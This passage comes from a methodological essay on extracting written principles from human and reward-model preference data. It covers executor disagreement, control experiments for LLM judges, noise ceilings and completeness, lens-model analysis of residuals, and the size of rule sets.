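The differences can be much larger in a single combination. On PRISM, with GPT-5.4-nano in all three roles, the language model matched 69.3% of the test labels, the majority vote 59.0% and the decision tree 51.2%.

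On average, the language model and the majority vote chose the same reply on 73.4% of test pairs. Combined with their accuracies, this implies that both were right on about 49% of pairs and both wrong on about 24%. The language model alone was right on 15%, and the majority vote alone on 11%. The language model was therefore wrong on about two-fifths of the pairs where they disagreed, which suggests that it followed a different rule on those pairs and did not simply apply the same list more accurately.

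The language model lost only two points on new pairs, while the majority vote lost almost nine. The greedy selection explains part of the difference, but a judge that relied heavily on principles that fail on new pairs should still have lost more than two points. Such a small loss would be expected if the model mostly used its own sense of which reply was better.

Some of the difference between executors may simply come from differences in their inputs. In the prompts that Clifford and colleagues published, the executor receives the user's request as a separate item, while the annotator receives only two "samples". If those samples left out the request, the language model had information that the votes were not based on.

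### Two models reading the same principle

Models can also disagree earlier, when they vote. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models annotate them. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair of replies 82.8% of the time. When both marked it as applicable, they picked the same reply 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% if they had picked at random.

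When a single model annotated the same principles again, it agreed with its earlier votes 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues reasonably take the difference between this figure and the 72% agreement between different models as evidence that models interpret principles differently, but the effect is smaller than the 72% alone suggests. Two models with identical tendencies would still disagree on 19.5% of votes, because one model disagrees with itself that often. That leaves only about 8 of the 28 points of disagreement to attribute to differences between models. Much of that comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano. Comparisons that involve it average 66% agreement, and the rest average 75%.

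Inconsistency within a single model is at least as worrying for anyone who hopes to use the principles as a standard. A fifth of the verdicts changed between runs, even though the researchers had set the models to give their most repeatable output.

Testing principles in batches may contribute to this. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the reply stays the same. Findeis and colleagues batched their principles to save money. They expected this effect to be weaker when a model compares two replies than when it rates one, but they didn't test this separately.

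### Why a high score may belong to the executor

Suppose a list of principles applies to 20% of pairs and gives the right answer on 70% of those. If the executor follows the list where it applies and guesses elsewhere, its accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 54\%.$$

Now suppose that the executor uses its own judgment on the remaining pairs and is right 65% of the time:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 66\%.$$

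The list is the same in both cases, so someone who reported "66% with the constitution" would credit the list with 12 points that came from the executor.

Instructions to the judge can reduce this problem but don't remove it. Findeis and colleagues told the judge to choose at random when no rule applied, and in a stricter version of the prompt they also told it not to follow its own opinion. Clifford and colleagues asked which reply was "better overall" based on the principles, which leaves more room for the judge's own preferences. Even with the first prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched only 39.5% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels when it used rules that GPT-4o had extracted. Guessing would have matched 50%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was evidently still choosing many of the replies it would have preferred without the rules.

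The risk is probably greater when the labels come from a reward model. Developers train chatbots and reward models on similar human preferences, so a language model given no rules may agree with a reward model on most pairs.

### Controls for written rules

The simplest control, which Krishnan and colleagues also used, is to run the same judge on the same pairs without rules. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did slightly better without the rules, so its 68.5% with them is no evidence that they helped. The rules may still be correct, because a list that accurately describes preferences the judge already shares has almost no room to improve the score. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the test as most useful for preferences that the judge lacks. On another set of human labels, they found that GPT-4o-mini did better on 1,000 new pairs with rules extracted from 100 pairs than without rules,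 for both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

A second control gives the judge rules that have nothing to do with the data. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, used rules such as preferring cats to dogs. They tested them on three kinds of data:

| Test data | Unrelated rules | Rules from the original method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 50 pairs | 62.5% | 92.0% |
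| UltraFeedback, clear differences only, 500 pairs | 46.95% | 71.2% |
| Human harmlessness labels, 500 pairs | 56.6% | 60.65% |

The extracted rules clearly matter on the first two datasets. On the harmlessness data, the judge beat guessing by 10.65 points with the extracted rules and by 6.6 points with rules about cats, so more than half of its advantage didn't depend on relevant rules. The remaining four points amount to about 20 pairs, and much of that difference could be due to chance.

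Unrelated rules, such as rules about cats, are an easier baseline to beat than no rules, because they discourage the judge from using its own opinion. A vague principle such as "prefer the more helpful reply" encourages the judge to use it. A list of vague principles could therefore beat the unrelated rules by a wide margin just by letting the judge choose the reply it prefers. Also comparing the list with the judge without any rules would reveal this.

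Findeis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with rules from a different group of people. They took two groups of PRISM participants from different regions, one that favoured the model Mistral-7B and one that disliked Llama-2-7B. On the first group's pairs, GPT-4o scored 77.2% with that group's rules, 50.0% with the other group's rules, and 58.3% without rules. The other group's rules are a good control because both lists look like plausible constitutions. However, the researchers had picked only pairs in which Mistral-7B won, so any rule that picked out Mistral's style would fit them, and the extracted rules did tend to favour concise replies.

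Reversing the labels and extracting a new list tests whether the judge responds to the rules at all. A judge that ignored the rules would have stayed near 26.9% on the reversed AlpacaEval data, and GPT-4o reached 66.4%. But inverting every choice GPT-4o makes without the rules gives 72.3%, so a single rule to pick the worse reply might have done as well as the whole list. Findeis and colleagues similarly suspect that a few contrary principles may push the model into an "opposite persona" that also affects pairs to which no principle applies. A more informative test would reverse one principle at a time and check that the judge's choices change only where that principle is relevant.

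Changing a detail that shouldn't affect the scores can also show whether a judge follows a rubric's descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of scoring scales but kept the description of each level, then converted the scores back. A judge that followed the descriptions would have given the same scores, apart from its usual variation between runs. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores from before and after renumbering agreed no more closely than the judge's scores from repeated runs. GPT-4o-mini, one of Clifford and colleagues' six models, had the largest drop in agreement on three of the benchmarks.

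The last control is to have a second model apply the rules. Findeis and colleagues gave their best list of rules for the reversed AlpacaEval labels to other models. GPT-4o, which had written the list, scored 70.0% with it, while Claude 3 Opus scored 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 59.7%. Both Claude models had scored far below 50% without the list, so much of its content carried over, but they still scored about ten points lower than GPT-4o.

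| Study | No rules | Unrelated or wrong rules | Reversed labels | Second executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Yes | Yes, another person's or group's | Yes | Yes |
| Henneking and Beger | No | Yes | No | No |
| Clifford and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the language model's accuracy comes from its own implicit policy, and the disagreement between executors supports this claim. But without a run that used no rules, their main results don't show whether the principles contributed most of the 14.5 points above guessing or almost none.

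### Better principles and executors that a reader can check

Clifford and colleagues propose improving the principles until a simple executor, such as a majority vote, works as well as a language model. A reader can check a majority vote by counting, but can't check a language model's choice that way.

Their refined method, ICAI+, changes only the discovery step. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards those with very low coverage or with accuracy below about 55%. If a principle's accuracy is above that but still mediocre, the discoverer receives examples where the principle succeeded and failed, then rewrites it. The original method produced principles such as preferring the reply with "more specific hashtags". Refined principles are broader and often contain exceptions, for instance a preference for concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

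| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's accuracy | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote's accuracy | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two annotators agree that a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two annotators agree on its direction | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The majority vote became nearly as accurate as the language model, so using a checkable executor loses little accuracy on these datasets. The two still chose different replies on more than a fifth of pairs, but each was right on about half of those, so their overall accuracies were similar. Decision trees also improved but reached only 62.3%, perhaps because a small tree represents a majority vote poorly.

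Averaged over the 18 combinations, the selected principles' coverage on test pairs rose from about 17% to 50% and their accuracy from about 60% to 62%, but the language model's score rose by only one point. The whole gain came from AlpacaEval, which had the smallest test set. The score barely changed on Chatbot Arena and fell slightly on PRISM. Clifford and colleagues conclude that coverage and accuracy are poor guides to how well a whole list will perform. Alternatively, the language model may never have relied much on the list, so a better list made little difference.

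Refinement may also have moved the hidden judgment into the annotator's votes instead of removing it. One refined principle prefers the reply with "the most correct and complete essential information". To vote on it, the annotator more or less has to decide which reply is better. A majority of such votes would resemble the language model's overall choice, so the two executors would agree more even if the list had become no more specific. If the refined wording had made the principles more precise, different annotators should also have agreed more, but their agreement on direction rose by less than a point and their agreement on whether a principle applied fell.

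When a model rewrites rules, they may drift towards the model's own standard. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found this drift when models reviewed and revised scoring rubrics, with three revising models and three datasets. ICAI+ has some protection because the model revises a principle against labelled examples, but the labels only constrain the wording on those examples.

Clifford and colleagues present the refinement as a first step. They leave open how to measure the quality of a principle, how to combine principles, and how to get different models to interpret them the same way. In the meantime, they recommend reporting the discoverer, annotator and executor along with any constitution. They also suggest sending people the pairs on which executors or annotators disagree. Those pairs show where a principle is too vague or where the list doesn't rank two conflicting principles.

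### How the variants compare

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, because the data, judges and list lengths all differ. Comparing each variant with the original method in the same experiment is more useful.

Henneking and Beger wanted principles that were less tied to one conversation. One example of an overly specific principle was to engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. In their first version, they ask the discoverer for more general principles and keep the one nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In the second, they also group preference pairs that differ similarly in content, style or sentiment, and show them to the discoverer three at a time.

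| Variant | Test data | Original method | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henneking and Beger, second version | Artificial | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| | UltraFeedback, clear differences only | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| | Human harmlessness labels | 60.65% | 60.75% |
| Clifford and colleagues, language model | Three human datasets | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Clifford and colleagues, majority vote | Three human datasets | 60.7% | 64.6% |

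When a language model applied the rules, neither variant improved much on ordinary human labels. The 0.1-point improvement on the harmlessness data is half a pair in 500, which is possible only because the judge saw each pair in both orders. The five-point gain on UltraFeedback is more convincing, but Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Showing the discoverer those ratings raised the first version's score from 73.8% to 76.8%, a larger gain than the more elaborate grouping gave. A reward model scores every reply, so a researcher extracting rules from one could show the discoverer those scores with no extra work.

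Other variants change where the candidate principles come from. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model argue over each pair as several personas, then extract principles from the debate. They report better average predictions than earlier principle-based methods on two benchmarks of creative work, using both language models and decision trees as judges. Some researchers have replaced the language model that proposes principles with a network that finds recurring features in the replies.

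*Beyond Preferences* takes half of its ten principles from annotators' written reasons and half from people's general statements about how AI should behave. It evaluates the resulting constitution with a survey instead of a reconstruction score. Of 51 participants, 80% personally preferred this constitution to one from the original method. That supports choosing it as a statement of values, but doesn't measure how well it predicts anyone's labels. When 50 other participants rated the principles individually, they showed no significant preference for either constitution's principles.

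## How much the rules leave unexplained

Clifford and colleagues' refined principles, combined by majority vote, matched 64.6% of people's choices on new pairs. How good that score is depends on the best score any predictor could reach, which is below 100% because people disagree about which reply is better and one person may choose differently on another day. The principles would have achieved 73% of the possible improvement over guessing if the best possible score on those pairs were 70%, but only 37% if it were 90%.

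### Completeness

Economists have the same difficulty with theories of behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting stock prices and a very poor result for predicting the Earth's orbit. They define a theory's completeness as the error it removes, compared with a naive guess, divided by the error that the best possible predictor would remove:

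$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{rules}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

The noise ceiling is the score of the best predictor among all functions of the same inputs. The error that predictor still makes is irreducible for those inputs.

Two of their examples give very different results. In the first, 179 students looked at 50 lotteries and stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each one. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, a formula with four adjustable numbers that allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. In the second, several hundred people imitated a fair coin by writing strings of eight heads and tails, and the task was to predict the last entry from the first seven. The naive guess was always a 50% chance of heads, and the theory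 assumed that people avoid streaks.

| | Lotteries: squared error | Coin flips: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guess | 103.81 | 0.2500 |
| Theory | 67.38 | 0.2492 |
| Best possible (estimated) | 65.58 | 0.2441 |
| Completeness | 95% | 14% |

Prospect theory removes 35% of the naive guess's error, close to the limit of about 37% for any formula that uses only the lottery. The limit exists because the students gave different answers to the same lottery. For people's fake coin flips, the paper's introduction puts completeness at 24%, but the errors in its results give 14%. Either way, the theory misses much of the predictable structure in the flips.

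Completeness also depends on which cases are tested. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play unfamiliar games. It predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another, but it was about two-thirds complete on both because the second set was easier to predict. On a third set, where one move was much more attractive than the others, it was 97% complete. A researcher could therefore raise a rule set's completeness by choosing easy pairs. A formula can also be highly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data, which economists measure as a lack of restrictiveness.

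### Estimating the noise ceiling

Nobody has the best possible predictor, so researchers have to estimate its score.

Fudenberg and colleagues use table lookup. They group identical cases, take the average response to each case in the training data, and use it to predict held-out responses. The method assumes nothing about the pattern, but its averages contain sampling error. If each case has $n$ training responses and the responses vary with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the lookup is

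$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

when the best possible error is $\sigma^2$. The estimated ceiling is therefore slightly too low and completeness slightly too high. Each lottery had about 160 training responses, and correcting for this lowers prospect theory's completeness from 95% to 94%. The correction matters more for the coin flips. The 128 possible openings had about 155 training strings each, which adds roughly 0.0016 to the lookup's error. That is small next to 0.2441 but large next to the 0.0059 that the lookup gained over guessing. With the correction, completeness drops from 14% to about 11%.

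Scoring a lookup table on the same responses used to build it has the opposite bias, because the table also fits the noise in them. Suppose three people choose between two replies by tossing coins. The majority choice matches 75% of their choices on average, even though nobody could predict a new choice correctly more than 50% of the time.

Table lookup rarely works for preference pairs, since the same two replies almost never recur. Researchers can instead ask several people to label each pair. If a share $q$ of people choose the more popular reply, the best predictor is right with probability $q$, but two randomly chosen people agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. When $q$ is 80%, they agree only 68% of the time. Agreement between annotators is therefore usually lower than the ceiling. If two people agree on a share $A$ of all pairs, the ceiling lies in the range

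$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80%. The ceiling is 80% if every pair is equally controversial, and 68% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A third and fourth label on each pair would narrow this range by helping to show which pairs are controversial.

The ceiling on how well rules can predict labels also depends on what varies between the repeated labels. Asking the same person twice gives a ceiling for predicting that person, which is normally higher than the ceiling for predicting a stranger. For a language model that judges replies, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that repeated samples from one prompt measure only the randomness in how the model generates text, not how much its verdicts depend on the wording of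 its instructions. A ceiling based on such repeats would be too high, because rules could reach it only by explaining the accidental effects of that wording.

Another option is to train a strong black-box model on the same labels. Its score on a large held-out test gives a lower bound on the ceiling, because no model can do better than the best possible predictor.

| Estimate | Ceiling tends to be | Completeness tends to be |
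|---|---|---|
| Lookup, scored on held-out responses | Too low | Too high |
| Lookup, scored on its own responses | Too high | Too low |
| Agreement between two annotators | Too low | Too high |
| Strong model, scored on held-out labels | Too low | Too high |

None of this is necessary for measuring fidelity, because a reward model gives the same reply the same score every time, so the maximum possible fidelity is 100%. Completeness is then the same as Burger's skill measure with the naive guess as the reference.

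### How much a few features capture

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's performance as the upper limit for predicting preference data. They converted each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses this difference using only 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. They then used logistic regression to predict people's choices from the features.

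They report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC compares pairs in which the annotator preferred the first reply with pairs in which the annotator preferred the second. It is the probability that the predictor gives the first reply a higher chance of winning in a random pair of the first kind than in a random pair of the second kind. For example, if the predictor gives the first reply chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 in three pairs where it won, and 0.5 and 0.2 in two pairs where it lost, five of the six comparisons are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC takes account of how the predictor ranks the pairs by confidence.

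The last column below divides the features' gain over 0.5 by the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the unweighted average of the five percentages above it. Dividing the average gains instead gives 0.172/0.266, or 65%. This figure is lower because it gives more weight to datasets where the reward model gains more, and the features did best on Chatbot Arena, where the reward model gained least. The five percentages range from 30% to 93%, which is probably more useful to know than either average.

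Even 65% is probably too high for a set of written rules. A better reward model would raise the ceiling, although an 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.1 points more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter one on the largest dataset. A bigger problem is that the regression used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. Movva and colleagues checked the descriptions by having a language model apply them to 300 pairs, and kept those whose results correlated significantly with the feature. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to pass. Someone applying the 32 descriptions by hand might therefore predict choices noticeably less accurately than the features do.

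### What the residual contains

The residual is the part of the judgments that the rules don't reproduce. In the example of the landlord who kept a deposit, suppose the rules predict that people will prefer the reply with practical steps, but an annotator chose the sympathetic one. The annotator may have clicked carelessly, which is noise. The rules may lack a principle about acknowledging distress. The choice may have depended on something the rules don't take as input, such as who the annotator was. Or the rules may have the right principles but combine them wrongly, for example if practical steps appeal to people only when the reply is also kind. These explanations call for different remedies, and only noise limits how good the rules can get.

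Disagreement caused by a missing rule can look like noise. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that received 1 point from one examiner and 7 and 8 from two others. The official marking rules set one range of scores for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and another for a correct answer with good reasoning, but don't specify which applies when the answer omits a decisive citation. On the disputed answers, all the human and machine graders recognised the same omission but classified it differently. Treating their disagreement as noise would lower the ceiling on how much rules could explain, even though adding one sentence to the rules might remove most of the disagreement.

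Movva and colleagues found evidence that two methods of extracting rules from preference data each miss things the other captures. On each of five datasets, they took the ten strongest features from their own method and the top ten principles from Findeis and colleagues' method, then predicted choices from both lists together. After accounting for the other list and the length of the replies, 34 of the 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles still contributed significantly. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, the principles missed both a preference for headings and lists and a dislike of refusals.

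HH-RLHF is a good example of missing inputs. A linear classifier on the full embeddings of the replies reached an AUC of 0.647, compared with 0.789 for the reward model and 0.587 for the 32 features. About 70% of the gap between the features and the reward model therefore remains even with the full embeddings. Either the embeddings lack information that the reward model gets from the text, or they contain it but a linear formula can't use it. Adding more features of the same kind would not have helped much.

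Most rule sets also leave out the annotator's identity. In the Community Alignment data, people generally disliked replies written in paragraphs instead of lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A single rule for everyone must get many of those annotators' choices wrong, and a ceiling for predicting an average person counts these errors as noise. Adjusting this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by up to 1.1%. Fudenberg and colleagues similarly made some variation that had been irreducible predictable by sorting people into three groups based on their answers to five lotteries. With the group included, the lookup table's error fell from about 66 to 55, though on a somewhat different set of people and lotteries.

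Interactions between inputs can be large. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4, and gave an overall score from 0 to 10. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 when the other ratings were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A weighted sum gives every extra point on a criterion the same value, so it would mispredict the scores of both weak and strong papers.

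One way to look for interactions is to fit a flexible model to the same inputs the rules use. Clifford and colleagues did this as part of their comparison of executors. They fitted LightGBM, which can represent interactions, to the original principles' votes, and it was less than a percentage point more accurate on new pairs than a simple majority. This suggests that interactions between those votes explain little of what the principles missed, though there may have been too few training pairs for LightGBM to learn them.

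### Separating noise from error

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) argue in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* that, with enough data, it's better to look for missing rules in the cases where the existing rules differ most from a good predictive model than in the cases where they differ most from the labels.

Let $p(x)$ be the share of people who would choose the first option in case $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the share that the rules predict. A single label $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. Labels vary around $p(x)$ with an average variance of $\sigma^2$. This variation is unrelated to the rules' error, so the cross term disappears when one expands the square:

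$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p-g)^2] + \sigma^2.$$

The first term on the right is the rules' real error and the second is noise. Now replace the label with the prediction $f(x)$ of a trained model. Since $f-g = (p-g)+(f-p)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p-g)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(p-g)(f-p)] + \mathbb{E}[(f-p)^2].$$

Two terms that depend on the model's error replace the noise term, and both shrink as the model improves.

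For example, suppose 70% of people would choose the first option, the rules predict 60% and the model predicts 68%. The rules' real squared error is 0.01. The expected squared difference between the rules and one person's label is 0.22, of which 0.21 is noise. The squared difference between the rules and the model is 0.0064, which is much closer to the real error. Averaging 21 labels on the same case would reduce the noise to 0.01, the same size as the rules' error.

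Agrawal and colleagues recommend comparing the rules with the model when the two extra terms in that comparison add up to less than $\sigma^2$. They assumed this was true once the model predicted new decisions better than the rules did. A sum below $\sigma^2$ isn't quite sufficient, because the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the model shares with the rules. If the model makes all the same mistakes, $f$ equals $g$ and the sum is still below $\sigma^2$, but the comparison finds nothing, however wrong both are.

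For preference data, the good model could be a reward model. Cases where its predictions differ from those of the rules are then better places to look for missing principles than individual annotators' labels. However, if the reward model is biased towards long replies, "prefer longer replies" would also look like a missing rule, so a researcher who wants to describe people's preferences would need to test the new rule on people.

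### Four rounds of moral rules

Agrawal and colleagues tried their method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, participants decide whether a car should stay on course and hit one group or swerve and hit another. The researchers used 15.2 million decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians.

Their initial rules gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a male executive or a dog, and added up the values on each side. The rules applied one penalty to a side if the car had to swerve to spare it, and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information.

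The largest disagreement between the rules and the data almost certainly came from faulty data. In this dilemma, the car was heading towards four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 participants, 99.4% apparently chose to kill the people, while the rules predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice. Ordinary variation among 649 people can't produce such a gap, which suggests a fault in how the website showed the dilemma or recorded the answers. Someone who examined the largest errors first would have started by trying to explain this one.

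The largest disagreements between the rules and the network made more sense. In many of them, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. Most participants spared the person, and the network predicted this. The rules often predicted the opposite, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in value between a person and a pet. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of either penalty, then looked for the next pattern. They did this for four rounds.

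| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rules | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Round 2: further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Round 3: combinations of two conditions | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Round 4: combinations of three conditions | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Table lookup, scored on its own data | 80.4% | 0.890 |

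With guessing as the naive baseline, the rules' completeness depends on which ceiling one uses and on how one measures error.

| Ceiling and measure | Initial rules | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Network, accuracy | 96% | 100% |
| Network, AUC | 94% | 99% |
| Table lookup, accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| Table lookup, AUC | 81% | 85% |

The lookup's 80.4% overestimates the ceiling. The lookup predicts the majority choice for each dilemma using the same decisions it's scored on, so it is always right about a dilemma that only one person saw. The network's 76.8% is a lower estimate of the ceiling, since a better model might find more structure. Measured by accuracy, the final rules are therefore between 88% and 100% complete.

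Completeness, like Burger's skill measure, depends on the baseline. Character values alone, without the two penalties, reached 71.9% accuracy. If that replaces guessing as the baseline, the initial rules' completeness relative to the network falls from 96% to 76%, and the improvement over the four rounds looks much larger.

Changing the rules to favour humans over animals led to new errors on dilemmas that set criminals against animals. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a preliminary version of the study with 12.5 million decisions, had already reported that participants didn't extend the usual protection to criminals. Giving criminals a lower value wasn't enough to explain this, so the researchers had to exempt them from the rule about humans and animals.

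A pattern found by searching through residuals may be a coincidence, so Agrawal and colleagues ran a new, preregistered experiment. They recruited about 2,000 participants for this and two other tests. Participants in this experiment chose whether to spare a dog or one of four people: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. The researchers varied which side the car was heading for and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Participants spared criminals 11% to 28% less than the other people in all 18 comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant.

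The other two tests mostly came out as predicted. In the first, participants penalised a child less for crossing illegally when the child was alone than when an adult was there too. Three of the four predicted effects were significant, but so was one of the eight comparisons where the researchers expected no effect. In the second, all eight predictions held. When nothing indicated whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, participants gave the benefit of the doubt to women and athletes but not to men or large people.

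### Whether the residual carries knowledge

A reward model's residual could be valuable judgment missing from the rules, or quirks that the rules are better without. Psychologists who study human judges have an equation that distinguishes the two. It comes from Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a judge infers something from a set of cues, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. Ledyard Tucker put the equation in its usual form in 1964.

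To apply it here, let the cues be the features that the rules name, and fit one linear score to people's ratings and another to the reward model's scores for the same replies, as in the earlier check for bias. Each judgment is then a fitted value plus a residual, and the residuals are uncorrelated with the features. The covariance between people's ratings and the model's scores is therefore the covariance of the two fits plus the covariance of the two residuals. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

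$$r = G\,R_h R_m + C\sqrt{1-R_h^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_m^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores. $R_h$ is the correlation between people's ratings and their linear fit, and $R_m$ is the correlation between the model's scores and their linear fit. $G$ is the correlation between the two fits, and $C$ is the correlation between the two residuals. If $C$ is positive, the part of the model's scores that the rules miss helps predict people's ratings.

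Suppose $R_h = 0.6$, $R_m = 0.8$ and $G = 0.95$. The first term is then 0.456. If the model's scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.60, the remaining 0.144 comes from the residuals, and $C$ is 0.30. The rules extracted from the model correlate with people's ratings at $G R_h = 0.57$, so replacing the model with its rules would reduce accuracy slightly.

If $C$ were zero, the model's correlation with people would be only 0.456, while its rules' correlation would still be 0.57. The rules would do better because they would keep the model's sensible use of the features and discard its quirks. Similarly, Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that linear models of clinical psychologists' diagnoses tended to be more accurate than the psychologists themselves.

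$C$ can be misleadingly low if each reply has only one human rating, because noise in the ratings pulls the correlation towards zero. Averaging several ratings per reply reduces this problem. A positive $C$ doesn't show what the rules miss, but if it falls when products of the features are added to both fits, interactions between features were part of what was missing. "Knowledge" here means only that the residual predicts people's ratings. $C$ will also be positive if annotators and the reward model both favour long replies and no rule mentions length.

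*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) proposes a related comparison for panels of human and machine raters who score summaries. It fits a rating model to each panel, accounting for summary quality, rater strictness and the aspect under review. It then checks whether the same summaries have large average residuals in both panels, ignoring the sign of the residuals. This can show that the same summaries are hard for both people and machines to rate consistently, but unlike $C$, it can't show that their ratings depart from the fitted model in the same direction.

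### Scores that the stated criteria cannot explain

Sometimes evaluators state their own criteria and rate each one, but their overall scores still don't follow from the ratings. Kitch and Shah tested this without assuming a weighted sum. They allowed any function in which a higher rating on a criterion never lowers the overall score, including those with thresholds or interactions between criteria.

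On 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews, a linear formula predicted the overall stars from ratings for six criteria, such as location and cleanliness, with a mean squared error of 0.245. The flexible method reduced this to 0.217. The researchers then fitted the best function of this kind directly to the test reviews, and its error was still 0.204. That figure is, if anything, too low, because the function could fit some of the noise in those reviews. Any rule of this kind based on the six ratings would therefore leave at least 94% of the flexible method's error. Kitch and Shah suggest adding information from the review text, which may mention things that the six criteria omit.

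The same problem affects academic reviewing. For ICLR 2024, the best function of the three criteria had a mean squared error of 1.25 on a ten-point scale, so it typically missed a reviewer's overall score by about 1.1 points. For the 2026 reviews, Kitch and Shah replaced each overall score with the score the shared function would give for the same criterion ratings. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest averages, this changed 16% of the decisions. Some of those reviewers may have had good reasons for their scores that the form didn't ask about.

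Differences between reviewers probably explain part of this, but not all of it. Kitch and Shah also examined reviews of the ICLR 2024 papers by two language models, so each set of reviews came from a single reviewer. The error that the criteria couldn't explain was 0.32 for GPT-4o and 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B, which made Llama almost as hard to predict from its own criteria as thousands of different people. GPT-4o's error may be lower partly because its scores varied less, since the errors aren't divided by the variance. Having Llama review the same papers several times would show how much of its error is random.

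*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variance in a language model's overall verdicts can be explained by the model's own scores on each criterion of a rubric, including squares of the scores and products of two scores. The scores explained 74% of the variance for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. If a model like this DeepSeek-R1 version applied a set of extracted principles, its scores on the principles would be weak predictors of its final choice, and a reader couldn't use them to work out why it preferred one reply.

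## The size of the rule set and what it buys

Adding rules usually explains more of a model's behaviour, and a long enough list can reproduce some models exactly. But people extract rules to read them, and the 12,802-rule list described below is hardly easier to read than the network it came from. A fidelity score therefore means little without the size of the rule set, which is itself hard to measure.

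### Ways to count

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists the usual measures for if-then rules: the number of rules, the most conditions in any rule, the number of different attributes they mention, the number of values each condition can take, and the overlap between rules. For a decision tree, researchers count the leaves or measure the depth, which is the length of the longest path from the top to a leaf. For written principles, they can count the principles or the words.

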